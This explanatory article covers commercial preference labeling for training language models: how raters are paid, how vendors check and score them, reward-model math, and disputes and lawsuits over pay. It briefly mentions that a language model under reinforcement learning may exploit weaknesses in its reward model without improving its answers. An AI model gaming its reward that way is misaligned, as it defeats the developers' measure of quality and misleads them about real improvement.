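# Piece-rate pay and agreement scoring in commercial preference labeling

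## What is preference labeling, and why do pay and checking matter?

Preference labeling is paid work in which a person, called a rater here, reads a prompt and two or more answers written by AI models, and says which answer is better. Job advertisements use many other titles for raters. Developers of large language models (the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) buy these judgments, or labels, in bulk and train their models on them. Most developers buy the labels from a vendor, a company that recruits, pays and checks raters, instead of hiring raters themselves.

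The labels are used in a training method called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides the method into three steps: train a model to follow instructions, collect human preferences and fit a second model to them, then use the second model to improve the first. AI models now produce many preference labels too, and Lambert reports that in academic work these perform about as well as human ones. But the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

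A developer who buys preference labels cannot see how carefully a rater read the two answers. The developer and the vendor can only choose how to pay for the work and how to check it, and those choices affect how long a rater spends on each pair and which answer the rater picks.

### One comparison, from prompt to label

The chip maker NVIDIA published a set of about 40,000 human comparisons in 2025, together with the instructions its raters worked from. One example in those instructions, which Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, reproduce, starts from the prompt "Who won the Euro 2024". The first answer is that Spain won on July 13th in Munich. The second is that England won on July 14th in Berlin. (Spain won, on July 14th in Berlin.)

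The rater first decides whether the task is valid, since some prompts, such as requests for medical advice, are out of bounds. The rater then grades each answer from one to five for correctness, clarity, complexity of language, length and overall helpfulness, and writes a few sentences justifying the helpfulness grade. After that, the rater compares the two answers on a scale that runs from "much better" for one to "much better" for the other, with no middle point. There is a separate option for pairs in which neither answer is any good. The rater explains the choice in 10 to 50 words, and may use a search engine but not an AI model. Under the instructions, the first answer in the football example is better because it gets what the user asked right, even though it contains two mistakes and the other answer contains one.

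That pair is easy because anyone who remembers the tournament can label it correctly without noticing that the date and the city are wrong. Suppose instead that both answers name Spain, but the better-written one wrongly puts the final in Munich while the plainer one correctly says Berlin. The wrong city may now determine which answer is better, but it is a subtle error, meaning a real fault that a quick reader will probably miss.

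Three to five raters independently judged each of NVIDIA's answer pairs. Wang and colleagues kept the three closest labels for each pair, discarded the pair if those labels were more than two points apart, and otherwise averaged them into one overall preference. The final training record contains only the prompt, the preferred answer and the rejected answer.

### How a reward model learns from many labels

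A reward model is a model trained on such records to predict which answers people prefer. It is usually a language model whose output layer the developer has replaced, so that it produces a single number, a score, for a prompt and an answer. No rater ever supplies that number. The training procedure has to infer it from the comparisons, and the standard way of doing so is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If *r*(A) and *r*(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, the probability that a person prefers A is

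$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

The further A's score is above B's, the more likely a person is to pick A. The probability is 50 percent when the scores are equal, 73 percent when A leads by one point, 88 percent when it leads by two, and 95 percent when it leads by three. Only the difference matters, so adding ten points to every score would not change these probabilities.

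The reward model's scores mean very little at first, and they are corrected record by record. For each record, training computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's choice. The penalty is 0.13 if the chosen answer already leads by two points and 2.13 if it trails by two. Training then adjusts the model to raise the chosen answer's score relative to the other's. Because the same parameters produce every score, answers that no rater has seen will also score higher if they have the features that chosen answers tend to share.

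The developer then has the language model write new answers, scores them with the reward model, and shifts the language model toward answers that score well. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), explains that developers add a penalty for straying too far from the starting model, because the language model may otherwise exploit weaknesses in the reward model without improving its answers. Some developers skip the reward model and train on the pairs directly, but they depend on the labels just as much.

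The formula has no term for whether an answer is true. In the earlier pair, if four in five raters prefer the Munich answer because it reads better, the score difference that best fits that pair alone is ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4 points, in favor of the answer with the wrong city. The fifth rater's vote keeps the difference from growing larger. That limit disappears if the developer trains only on the consensus label, the one most raters chose.

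### Who buys, who labels, who checks

*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) lists data providers such as Scale AI and Mercor among the suppliers of the companies that build large models. Anthropic, which makes Claude, says in a statement quoted in *Decoding Alignment* (2025) that it works with several "data work platforms", which engage and manage the workers, and that the work includes selecting preferred model outputs.

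The developer and the vendor agree on detailed instructions and a schedule, and the vendor delivers labels in weekly batches. Lambert gives six weeks as a typical delivery period and about $500,000 as the price of a smaller contract. He expects developers to discard more of the early batches, when both sides are still working out what they want. The vendor finds the raters, some of whom are specialists. For NVIDIA, Scale AI had to supply people with a relevant degree for the science questions and people with software engineering experience for the programming questions. Across data work in general, *Data Work in Egypt* (2026) finds that most workers reach their tasks through online platforms, as independent providers rather than employees. In many projects, a second worker, the reviewer, then checks, corrects or grades the rater's work.

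Each party sees a different part of the labeling process. Raters see the prompt, the answers, the instructions and their rate of pay. Where they judge independently, as NVIDIA's did, they don't see each other's labels. A reviewer sees the rater's label and any written reason. The vendor has the submissions and is well placed to know how long they took. The developer gets the labels and whatever else the vendor chooses to share. Mercor says on its website that outside vendors can keep their costs down by obscuring how much time raters spent and what their backgrounds are. Mercor sells a rival service at an hourly price, so it has a commercial incentive to make this claim.

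Data from NVIDIA, which has no commercial interest in this point, give the complaint some support. Scale AI managed the raters for three parts of the collection, and Translated managed those for the multilingual part. Scale AI's raters mostly chose the firm "better", while Translated's clustered around the middle of the scale. Wang and colleagues can only guess why. Scale AI may have trained its raters, openly or not, to commit themselves, or the multilingual prompts may have been easier. A buyer who knew how each vendor instructed and graded its raters could at least have tested the first guess.

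The developer also cannot easily judge a rater by results. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, point out that one rater's labels are pooled with everyone else's, often along with AI-generated labels, and that the finished model's performance is a late and noisy measure of any one person's effort. Careful work takes the rater more effort, and the company cannot observe whether the rater made that effort. Economists call this problem moral hazard.

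### Forms of pay and forms of checking

A *piece rate* is a fixed payment for each completed task, however long it takes. *Hourly pay* depends on the time worked. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), a project with 3,603 raters in five countries, the vendor set hourly rates between $28 and $90 according to country and education. Under *time-capped hourly pay*, the vendor sets a maximum paid time for each task. A rater who reaches the cap earns nothing more for spending longer on the task, just like a rater on a piece rate.

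Researchers who study raters often pay them in other ways. A *flat study fee* is one payment for taking part, whatever the answers. An *accuracy bonus* is extra money for answers the experimenter knows are correct. Even when a study quotes an hourly rate, the work may be too short to resemble a job. *PrivacyAlign* (2026) paid its 599 raters £10 an hour but limited each to a single batch of six items, so raters who rushed could not move on to more items.

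Checking takes four main forms, and they differ in what they compare a label with.

| Check | What happens | What the label has to match |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | A second worker checks, corrects or grades the submission | The reviewer's judgment |
| Consensus | Several raters judge the same item | The label that most of them chose |
| Gold question | The vendor mixes in an item with a known answer | The answer on file |
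| Self-consistency check | The same item comes round twice | The rater's own earlier label |

An *agreement score* is the share of a rater's labels that match those of a reviewer or of other raters. Projects can use it to decide who gets work. *PLLuM* (2025), a project to build Polish language models, admitted raters to live labeling only if their agreement with expert labels reached a set threshold. Of the four checks, only the gold question compares a label with an answer meant to be correct, and it tests for subtle errors only if its author planted one. A rater who overlooks the wrong city both times will pass a self-consistency check.

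### Why agreement is not accuracy

Many comparisons have no right answer. Two careful people can differ over which of two poems is better, or whether a short reply beats a thorough one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that preference data are not ground truth in the way that a mathematical dataset's labels are. Researchers sometimes want to record these differences between people. The raters in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* were told to follow their own opinion rather than an outside standard. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), pooling many people's choices yields one score that depends on who did the labeling and how the developer combined the results, rather than a neutral human preference.

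A low agreement score is weak evidence of careless work on items where careful readers disagree. If 60 percent of careful readers would prefer the first answer, two careful raters drawn at random will agree 52 percent of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), barely above the 50 percent expected if both chose at random. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) cites an agreement rate of 63 percent for Anthropic's early raters. Either careless work on clear pairs or careful work on close ones could produce that rate.

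In other comparisons, a fact settles which answer is better, or should, and high agreement can mean that every rater missed it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that a rater may reward a confident tone in a wrong answer. If most raters do so, the consensus will also be wrong. Correctness is a common concern in this work. Wang and colleagues searched the written reasons in NVIDIA's data for words such as "accurate", "missing" and "wrong", and found at least one word from their list in 49 percent of the reasons, and in 62 percent of those for science and mathematics. The words are a loose indicator, since the list also includes "information", and they don't show whether the rater had looked anything up.

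Both kinds of disagreement look alike in a vendor's records. Wang and colleagues give two reasons for discarding pairs on which raters remained far apart: the task was too subjective, or raters had missed something important. The first is a fair reason to drop the pair, but in the second case a rater may have noticed what the others missed, which would make the pair one of the most valuable in the set.

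### What a careful rater earns

Two raters receive the pair in which one answer names the wrong city. One reads both answers and chooses the better-written one. The other looks up the final, finds the mistake and chooses the plainer answer. Does the second rater earn more or less than the first for checking?

At a hypothetical piece rate of $2 for a task that normally takes six minutes, a rater earns $20 an hour, but one who spends twelve minutes on each task earns only $10. An hourly wage of $20 would cover the extra time in full. If that wage were capped at eight paid minutes per task, the rater would earn $2.67 for the same twelve minutes, or about $13 an hour. Raters also can't know beforehand which pairs are worth checking. If one pair in ten contains a subtle error, spending six extra minutes on every pair adds up to an hour of checking for each error found.

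Whether the second rater's label counts as correct depends on how it is checked. A reviewer or a consensus of raters who missed the mistake will count it as wrong, while a reviewer who reads the written reason and looks up the city will count it as right. If the score determines bonuses or access to further tasks, it can matter more to the rater than the six minutes. Researchers can in principle measure both effects by testing whether raters find fewer subtle errors when the same tasks pay by the piece instead of by the hour, and whether raters who correctly disagree with the majority end up with lower scores and less work.

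## How do vendors pay raters?

Vendors use piece rates, hourly pay and time-capped hourly pay, and nobody appears to have counted how many raters work under each. The closest thing to an estimate covers what developers pay vendors, not what vendors pay raters. In a guide for customers, micro1, a vendor that supplies specialists to AI developers, writes that most vendors and clients settle on a flat price per task, which depends on the task's complexity, but it gives no figures. It adds that in many such cases the vendor has to pay its workers by the hour, so the use of flat prices doesn't show how many raters earn a piece rate.

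Job advertisements are no better as a count, though they give the opposite impression. *The AI Training Rate Card*, an analysis by the job board AITraining.jobs of its own listings, found 3,988 open roles with a stated hourly rate on December 4th, 2026. That total excludes roles that pay by the piece, and an advertised hourly rate may come with a time limit on each task. *Julián Posada on the People Powering AI and the Platforms Exploiting Them* (Hendrix, 2026) still describes platforms that pay by the task as the place where many people label AI training data. That description covers data labeling in general, including the labels behind face recognition. Piece rates are clearly common in that wider trade, but it is unknown whether they are usual for preference labeling.

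### What two vendors advise

Mercor's *Incentive Structures*, a guide for developers who are about to buy data, lists advantages and drawbacks of paying per task. The developer knows exactly what each label will cost, and the vendor has a reason to cut its own costs and may pass on the savings. The first drawback Mercor lists is that workers rush. They earn most by finishing as many tasks as they can, so Mercor expects them to skim the instructions and do the least that will keep them out of trouble. They also benefit from choosing easy tasks over hard ones, which leaves the developer short of labels on the hard ones. For example, a rater paid per task would do better to skip a long technical answer with one wrong step in it, if the platform allows skipping.

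Piece rates also become outdated. To set one, the vendor has to estimate how long the task takes, how many people will review it and how much profit will remain. Mercor says this can take weeks and that the instructions are almost certain to change within a month. If the developer then asks raters to look up every date and the price stays the same, the raters earn less per hour.

Under hourly pay, the developer can change the instructions without renegotiating, and raters lose nothing by taking on longer items. micro1 argues that hourly pay encourages workers to double-check, while a piece rate discourages them even from rereading the instructions or asking a question. But workers paid by the hour have little reason to be quick. Mercor's remedies include hiring people whose backgrounds the developer can inspect, and tracking each worker's time so that managers can deal with "obvious outliers".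 micro1 likewise recommends auditing each worker's hours against the project's average. These audits can bring back some of the pressure to hurry, because a rater who looks up facts that others let pass will be slower than average, and a manager who sees only the times can't tell that rater from one who is idling.

Mercor also describes mixed schemes. A vendor can add a bonus for each task to an hourly wage, set a maximum paid time per task, or vary a piece rate with the quality or complexity of the work. Paying for quality requires an objective measure of it, and Mercor expects workers to dispute the results. A maximum paid time discourages workers from accepting complex tasks that will take longer.

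Mercor and micro1 both recommend hourly pay, and both have a financial interest in it. Mercor adds a fixed percentage to what the worker earns, and micro1 bills customers monthly for the hours worked. Neither company's guide offers data showing that hourly raters produce better labels. The guides' descriptions of who gains when raters hurry follow from arithmetic, so readers don't have to trust the companies to accept them. Experiments are needed to measure how much raters actually hurry.

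### The developer's contract and the rater's contract

The developer's money reaches the rater through two contracts. In the first, the developer agrees to pay the vendor. Scale AI's standard customer contract, the *Scale Main Services Agreement* (2024), allows "Remote Workers" to carry out part of some services. In the second, the vendor sets its own terms for those workers. The two contracts can use different units of payment.

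Suppose a developer pays a vendor $6 for each comparison, and the vendor pays raters $20 an hour. A comparison that takes six minutes costs the vendor $2 in wages and leaves it $4. One that takes eighteen minutes leaves it nothing. The raters lose no money by being careful because they are paid by the hour, but the vendor loses 33 cents for every extra minute they take. micro1 warns that vendors in this position have a strong incentive to tell their workers to finish as fast as possible and to deliver the lowest quality the contract allows.

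A vendor can pressure raters to work faster without changing their hourly rate. It can set time targets, give more work to faster raters, or cap the paid time at twelve minutes. A developer who learns only that raters are paid by the hour may wrongly conclude that they have no reason to rush.

If the vendor instead charges a percentage on top of wages, as Mercor does, the developer pays for the extra minutes. With a 25 percent fee, the vendor earns 50 cents on a six-minute comparison and $1 on a twelve-minute one, so it has no reason to hurry raters and some reason to let the work run long. The developer then has the motive to limit time. *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should be Held Accountable* (Dias, 2026) summarizes findings by the Dutch research group SOMO that technology companies can affect the conditions of workers they don't employ by cutting costs and demanding tight deadlines.

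### From cents per task to dollars per hour

Scale AI's two platforms show how the advertised form of pay has changed. The older one, Remotasks, paid by the task. Tan and Cabato (2023) interviewed 36 current and former Remotasks workers in the Philippines for *Behind the AI boom, an army of workers in ‘digital sweatshops’*, a *Washington Post* investigation. These workers mostly labeled images and video, though some people on the platform edited text for language models. All but two said that Remotasks had delayed, reduced or canceled payments for finished work. One woman spent four hours on a task that was supposed to pay $2 and received 30 cents. A former employee of Scale AI's Philippine subsidiary said that the rate on some projects fell from $10 a task to less than one cent after Remotasks expanded to India and Venezuela in 2021.

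Scale AI told the newspaper that its pay system was "continually improving" and that payment delays or interruptions were extremely rare. A week after the report, Scale AI's *Scale and Remotasks* (2023) added that the company's economists reviewed pay every quarter against local costs such as rent and healthcare. It also cited an anonymous survey of more than 5,000 workers, nearly 75 percent of whom rated their satisfaction at four or five out of five. Fairwork, an outside research project that grades platforms on minimum labor standards, gave Scale AI and Remotasks one point out of ten the same year, according to Oxford Internet Institute's *New Oxford Report Sheds Light on Labour Malpractices* (2023).

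Outlier, which Scale AI founded in 2023, recruits people to write prompts and judge language models' answers, and it advertises hourly pay. In October 2025, AFP (2025) found listings at $30 to $50 an hour for specialists such as biologists and Malay speakers. By November 2026, Outlier was offering up to $180 an hour to doctors in the United States, up to $12.50 for work in Swahili in Tanzania and up to $7.50 for work in Tagalog in the Philippines. The 2026 figures come from an essay by the Yale researcher Julián Posada in *Rest of World* magazine, summarized in Infobae's *Las plataformas que entrenan IA contratan a médicos y abogados* (2026). Cardiologists also devise complex cases for the AI system, so qualifications account for part of the gap in pay.

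Rates vary almost as much between vendors. For roles in law, medicine and finance open to people in the United States, AITraining.jobs found a median of $300 an hour at Surge AI and $24 at Volga Partners. In a typical category of work, the highest-paying platform advertised a little over four times the rate of the lowest-paying. However, the categories are broad and cover much more than comparing answers.

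Hourly pay has not simply replaced piece rates. Remotasks ran an hourly program in Venezuela until 2021, according to Infobae, and Outlier has added payments for volume to its hourly rates. In October 2026, Reuters' *Privacy group files complaints against Scale AI over alleged worker surveillance* reported bonuses of $100 to $200 for completing 200 tasks in 24 hours. Thomas Le Bonniec, who studied the platform for the Paris research group DiPLab, learned of them from interviews with workers. The bonus adds 50 cents to $1 a task, but only for workers who reach 200. To do that in 12 hours of work, a rater would have to finish a task every 3.6 minutes. The bonus could lead raters to skip a search even though their hourly wage would pay for the time.

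Scale AI did not immediately respond to Reuters, which does not say how many workers received these offers. DiPLab and the group Reversing.Works followed 35 European contributors in their study of Outlier, according to La Nación's *Cómo es trabajar de entrenar y evaluar a una IA* (2026). That is too few to establish how common any practice is on a platform with more than 900,000 freelancers.

### What an advertised rate leaves out

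An advertised hourly rate applies only to the hours the vendor agrees to count. For AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, two reporters interviewed more than 50 people who worked for Outlier and its competitors, nearly all of them training language models. One was a student in Brighton whose starting rate was $15 an hour. Over three months he did about 36 hours of paid work and 12 hours of unpaid training. At the full rate, he would have averaged $11.25 an hour, but he earned less than that because Outlier paid a lower rate for overtime. Other Outlier workers estimated their hourly earnings with unpaid time included. One in Portugal estimated around $4, one in the United States less than $5, and one in Germany $7. These are rough guesses from people who agreed to talk to reporters and who may well have had worse experiences than most.

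The rate can also depend on which task the platform assigns. *Training large language models on my loved ones' data* (circe) describes a friend of the writer who sets mathematics problems for Outlier at an advertised $50 an hour. Half of his tasks are reviews of other people's problems, for which Outlier pays $25. If both kinds of task take equally long, he averages $37.50 an hour. His average is lower if it includes the unpaid time he spends on the introduction and on problems that the AI model solves too easily.

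Raters can also go unpaid while they wait for work. A communications specialist whom the news site Bianet calls Victoria went from 20 paid hours a week to three hours in total over her last two weeks on a project, after its workforce had tripled. She spent much of those two weeks refreshing the screen, unpaid. Online work in general has long involved unpaid hours. Workers on freelance and task platforms averaged more than eight and a half unpaid hours a week in a survey reported in *New Fairwork study exposes the precarious working conditions of online work platforms* (Howson, Valente and Graham, 2022).

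Rates can also fall from one project to the next. Infobae describes a designer who labeled videos for Meta at $21 an hour, a case Posada took from the journalist Josh Dzieza. The project ended, and within days the same work reappeared under a new name at $16 an hour.

Scale AI told AFP that it makes its pay bands clear and that its hourly rates meet or exceed the minimum wage in the countries where it operates. The workers mostly complain about hours that the rate does not cover, so both accounts could be true of the same person. But AlgorithmWatch found British advertisements for Outlier offering less than the national minimum wage of £12.21. Outlier replied to the reporters but did not answer their specific questions.

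### When time-capped pay acts like a piece rate

Vendors apply time limits in different ways, which affects raters who want to check something. AlgorithmWatch describes a common pattern at Outlier, where a timer runs during the task and, when the expected time is over, the worker can abandon the task or continue at a reduced rate. On some projects, a worker who also exceeds the overtime allowance gets nothing for the task. A teacher with a doctorate said she fixed one of two faults the system had flagged in her work, but ran out of time looking for the other and wasn't paid for the task.

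The table gives a rater's earnings from one comparison under five schemes. The hourly rate is $20, the expected time is 30 minutes, and all the figures are hypothetical.

| Scheme | Finished in 15 minutes | Finished in 30 minutes | Finished in 45 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay, no cap | $5 | $10 | $15 |
| Paid time capped at 30 minutes | $5 | $10 | $10 |
| Half rate after 30 minutes | $5 | $10 | $12.50 |
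| No pay if the task runs over 30 minutes | $5 | $10 | $0 |
| Piece rate of $10 | $10 | $10 | $10 |

Up to the limit, capped pay works like an ordinary hourly wage. A rater who finishes a task in 15 minutes earns $40 an hour on a piece rate but still $20 an hour on capped pay, so a capped rater gains nothing by rushing an easy comparison. If no other task is waiting, finishing early reduces the capped rater's pay, and it makes sense to spend the remaining minutes looking things up.

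When a vendor caps the paid time on a task, the rater earns nothing for minutes past the limit, as under a piece rate. A reduced overtime rate softens this. Forfeiting the whole payment for running over is harsher than a piece rate, which at least pays slow workers their fee. A rater who is close to the limit and suspects that an answer gives the wrong city then has to decide whether to risk the payment for the entire task by searching. If the search has a one in four chance of running over, it costs the rater an average of $2.50 on a $10 task.

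The effect of a cap on paid time per task therefore depends mainly on how high the vendor or developer sets it. A cap that few careful raters reach has little effect, but if careful raters regularly exceed it, their hourly wage becomes a piece rate, while faster raters still earn the advertised amount. A language specialist at Outlier told AlgorithmWatch that tasks with a one-hour limit were generally too hard to finish in an hour.

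The time limit for a task can also change during a project. Bianet reported in October 2026 that Victoria was doing well until the client, a leading AI laboratory, sharply cut the time allowed for each task. After that, she received no pay for tasks that ran over. This is a single anonymous account, and neither the vendor nor the laboratory has replied to it because Bianet doesn't name them. But it matches what Outlier workers told AlgorithmWatch.

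### Withheld pay

Raters can finish on time and still not be paid. Outlier pays after verifying that the work was done correctly, according to a reading of the platform's terms in DeleteMe's *Is Outlier AI a Scam*, and workers have no clear way to appeal. The terms also let Scale AI suspend payments while it investigates a worker's tasks, and keep "some or all amounts accrued" if it decides there was a violation. Cook, in *Scale AI platform offers US doctors up to $180 an hour*, takes this wording from Posada's essay. Scale AI may also close an account immediately, without notice and for any reason. Posada traced the provisions to the terms that Remotasks workers accepted in 2021, so the company kept its power to withhold pay when it changed to hourly rates.

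Remotasks put work through several levels of review before paying the worker. Tan and Cabato found that workers whose submissions failed might have to redo them, accept as little as 2 percent of the original payment, or receive nothing. Scale AI said that trained specialists handled pay disputes.

In one of AlgorithmWatch's cases, a worker in India did preference labeling, comparing pairs of AI answers for about five hours a day over three days, and earned roughly $20 to $30. While he waited for the money, Outlier emailed him that he had broken its policy and suspended his account. He received nothing. Outsiders can't determine whether he had broken a rule. Terms like these give raters a reason to avoid any label that a reviewer might reject, since a rejection can mean they earn nothing instead of their hourly rate.

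### The lawsuits

Steve McKinney, a former Outlier worker, sued Scale AI in San Francisco in December 2024. His complaint alleged that the company attracted workers with rates of $25 to $40 an hour and then used algorithms to reduce or deny their pay, according to New England Biz Law Update's *AI company sued for wage theft, misclassification* (2025). McKinney also alleged that Scale AI docked pay when tasks took longer than the company had estimated, according to *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline*, an article by King & Siegel, a law firm that represents workers in such disputes.

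The legal question was whether Scale AI had wrongly treated its workers as independent contractors. California law presumes that a worker is an employee unless the company can prove otherwise, and employees are entitled to a minimum wage and overtime pay. This matters for careful raters because a minimum wage would guarantee them a level of earnings that contractors on a piece rate, or on hourly pay with a cap, are not guaranteed.

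The case will probably not produce an answer. Scale AI and the other defendants agreed to pay $12.5 million, but they deny breaking the law and maintain that the workers were contractors. The settlement covers people who did this work while living in California between December 2020 and February 2026. Lawyers may receive up to about $4.2 million, which would leave at least about $8.3 million for workers before other costs. The court gave preliminary approval and scheduled a final hearing for October 30th, 2026. Infobae reports that the judge had not ruled as of November 17th.

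The second case is Mercor, which recommends hourly pay. In *Incentive Structures*, Mercor advises developers to engage workers as contractors for most projects and offers to handle the risk of misclassifying them. Koo (2026), in *AI Startup Misclassified 30K Workers, Suit Says*, reported that a worker sued Mercor in a Texas federal court in May 2026, alleging that it had misclassified more than 30,000 people. The complaint alleges that Mercor sets the rates, controls the hours, monitors workers' screens with a program called Insightful, and deducted hours before paying. If the last allegation is right, even a plain, uncapped hourly wage may not cover all the time a rater works.

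Mercor's response so far has been procedural. *AI Startup Says Worker Must Arbitrate Misclassification Suit* (Morse, 2026) reports that the company asked the judge in June to send the dispute to arbitration, and that it wants each worker to proceed individually. The court issued an order on that request and on a motion to dismiss on November 12th, but the order's text was still unpublished four days later, according to Infobae. Arbitration is usually private, so an order in Mercor's favor would make the public less likely to see how the company counted its workers' hours.

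## How do vendors score raters' work?

Labeling companies recommend combining several checks. A rater takes an entry test, then answers hidden gold questions during ordinary work. The vendor also compares at least some of the rater's other labels with those of a reviewer or other raters. It uses the results to score the rater, and the score helps it decide who gets more work and, on some platforms, whose work it pays for.

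Companies publish more about checking labels in general than about checking preference labels. Two accounts by Scale AI and a guide by Mercor deal with comparisons of model answers. The manuals for Appen's and Toloka's labeling platforms and for Scale AI's Rapid product cover all kinds of labeling, from sorting photographs to transcribing speech. These manuals describe the settings a customer can choose, but not how many preference-labeling projects use them.

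### The entry test

Appen's entry test, called "quiz mode", consists entirely of gold questions, and the customer sets the pass mark. According to Appen's *Frequently Asked Questions*, workers who fail receive no pay and can never work on that job. Scale AI's *Production Workflow*, the manual page for Rapid, recommends at least five training tasks, which every worker must complete to a set standard before starting. It advises customers to make these fairly easy because workers are seeing the material for the first time. A rater could pass them all and still miss subtle errors in the live work.

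For comparisons of model answers, Mercor also recommends that raters first grade example comparisons with agreed answers, so that they all apply the same criteria. It then advises customers to review each new rater's first few tasks closely before assigning more.

### Gold questions during the work

A hidden gold question works only if the rater can't recognize it. Rapid presents gold questions exactly like live tasks and automatically removes workers whose accuracy falls below the threshold. Scale AI tells customers to prepare at least 30 gold questions and refresh them weekly, in case workers learn to recognize them. The questions should be harder than the entry test. Scale AI suggests adding harder ones if workers average around 90 percent on them but auditors find lower accuracy in their work.

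Toloka's *How to check Tolokers*, last updated in 2023, recommends that gold questions make up at least 1 percent of all tasks. In one example, Toloka calculates a rater's first score after seven gold questions, bases later scores on the most recent ten, and denies access to anyone below 75 percent. A rater who answered two of the first seven incorrectly would score 71 percent and lose access. But at the 1 percent minimum, a rater would complete about 700 tasks before receiving a first score.

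Someone also has to decide the right answer, which is difficult when the question is partly a matter of taste. Scale AI faced this problem when it collected preferences for OpenAI's work on GPT-2, a forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT. Raters read a piece of text with several possible continuations and chose, for example, the most positive or the most descriptive one. Scale AI first had several of its most trusted raters answer a small share of the items. If nearly all of them chose the same continuation for an item, it became a gold question with that answer. Scale AI opened the task to its other raters only once it had enough gold questions.

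Clear items pass this filter more often than ambiguous ones, so the gold questions don't represent the whole project. Scale AI accepted this because it mainly wanted to catch cheats and unqualified workers, and to leave room for honest differences of taste. But a subtle error, such as a wrong city, becomes a fair test only if nearly every trusted rater catches it. If they all miss it, the worse answer goes into the answer key, and if only half notice it, they don't reach a consensus and the pair never becomes a gold question.

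Raters on one Scale AI project found a different weakness. They had to pick the most descriptive of four continuations, and the right answer was very often the longest, so they could just pick the longest option and stay within the company's quality limits. Scale AI admits that this was "far more lucrative than acting honestly". An audit found that quality had dipped, and the average time per task had started to fall. The company responded by adding gold questions in which the longest option was wrong and giving them extra weight.

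A customer can also accept more than one answer to a gold question. Appen's platform allows this for multiple-choice questions, according to Appen's *Guide to Test Questions in Quality Flow*. In preference labeling, a customer could accept either answer when the comparison is close.

### Reviewing some tasks, or all of them

At the time of the OpenAI project, Scale AI had several people work on most tasks, one after another or in parallel. It graded each person against the finished version and held batches back to relabel doubtful items. But OpenAI wanted about 5,000 labels an hour, each in under 30 minutes, so Scale AI returned each label after only one person had seen the item and relied on gold questions and audits to check the work.

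Other projects fall between these extremes. Scale AI's generative AI platform shows workers what percentage of tasks its auditors have accepted, fixed or not yet examined, and the average time per task. CrowdGen, a platform for freelance data work, says in *How do I avoid work rejection and non-payment?* that humans review every submission. In its case for hourly pay, Mercor points out that a vendor charging a fixed price per label has a reason to review as little as possible.

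It also matters whether the reviewer sees the rater's answer before forming an opinion. For expert-level reasoning problems, Scale AI has one expert solve the problem and a second solve it blind. If their answers differ, they discuss the problem until they agree, and another person makes a final check. A blind reviewer can't simply approve the first answer, and the discussion gives an expert who found an error a chance to point it out. Scale AI describes this procedure for problems with a correct answer, though, not for preference labels.

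AI models now do much of the reviewing. Scale AI's *How We Engineer World-Class Data at Scale* (2026) describes a system in which AI agents check every annotation, including rankings of model responses, against the project's rules, and human experts handle the difficult cases. The agents must match the performance of expert human reviewers before deployment, but this would not correct any blind spots those reviewers share. The company also claims that the laboratories it works with accept 97 percent of its data on the first pass. That figure measures what customers accept, and a customer could easily accept a label that favors a response that names the wrong city.

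Some evidence suggests that AI reviewers can miss many errors. On Scale AI's most advanced set of reasoning problems, a single model detected 23 percent of the incorrect answers, while a more elaborate method detected 82 percent. These are the company's own results, and errors in reasoning problems may be easier or harder to find than errors in ordinary comparisons. But the gap is wide enough that buyers have reason to ask which kind of AI reviewer a vendor uses.

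### Comparing raters with one another

Instead of paying a reviewer, a customer can give the same item to several raters and score them by consensus. According to Toloka's 2023 manual page *Majority vote*, an answer counts as correct if enough raters choose it, for example three out of five. A rater's score is the percentage of their answers that match the majority.

The customer decides how many matching answers to require. When five raters choose between two options, at least three will always agree. If the customer requires three matching answers, Toloka counts a mistake against both raters in the minority of a 3–2 split, although the split suggests that the choice was close. If the customer requires four, Toloka would leave that item out of everyone's score. It would still count a mistake against a rater who disagreed with the four others, even if only that rater had looked up the city.

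Toloka advises customers not to use majority voting for tasks without a correct answer, and gives "Which image do you like best?" as an example. Preference-labeling projects often mix questions like this with ones that have a factual answer.

Gold questions avoid the problem of shared mistakes if their answers are right, but the customer has to pay raters for labels it already has. Toloka suggests combining accuracy on gold questions and agreement with the majority, so customers can ban frauds without overspending on tests.

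Overlap is especially weak as a check in a small team. In *How Do You Grade the Graders?*, Khan describes designing checks for three people who transcribed, translated and summarized calls to a health hotline in Mozambique. A mistake all three made would look like consensus, so Khan's team hid three recordings with trusted answers in every batch of 30.

### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

Suppose a rater and a reviewer judge the same 100 pairs, each containing a longer and a shorter answer. The figures are hypothetical.

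| | Reviewer chose the longer answer | Reviewer chose the shorter answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater chose the longer answer | 76 | 9 | 85 |
| Rater chose the shorter answer | 9 | 6 | 15 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

They agree on 76 + 6 = 82 pairs, so raw agreement, the simplest agreement score, is 82 percent. But both usually choose the longer answer, and two people with that habit would often agree even without reading the answers. If each chose the longer answer 85 percent of the time, independently of the other, they would both choose it in 72.25 percent of pairs (0.85 × 0.85) and both choose the shorter one in 2.25 percent (0.15 × 0.15). Their expected agreement by chance is therefore 74.5 percent.

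Cohen's kappa, a statistic for two raters, measures how far they got beyond that level, as a share of the distance to perfect agreement:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.82 - 0.745}{1 - 0.745} \approx 0.29$$

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 if the two always agree and 0 if they agree no more often than expected by chance. If each person had chosen the longer answer in half of the pairs and they had still agreed on 82, chance agreement would have been 50 percent and kappa 0.64.

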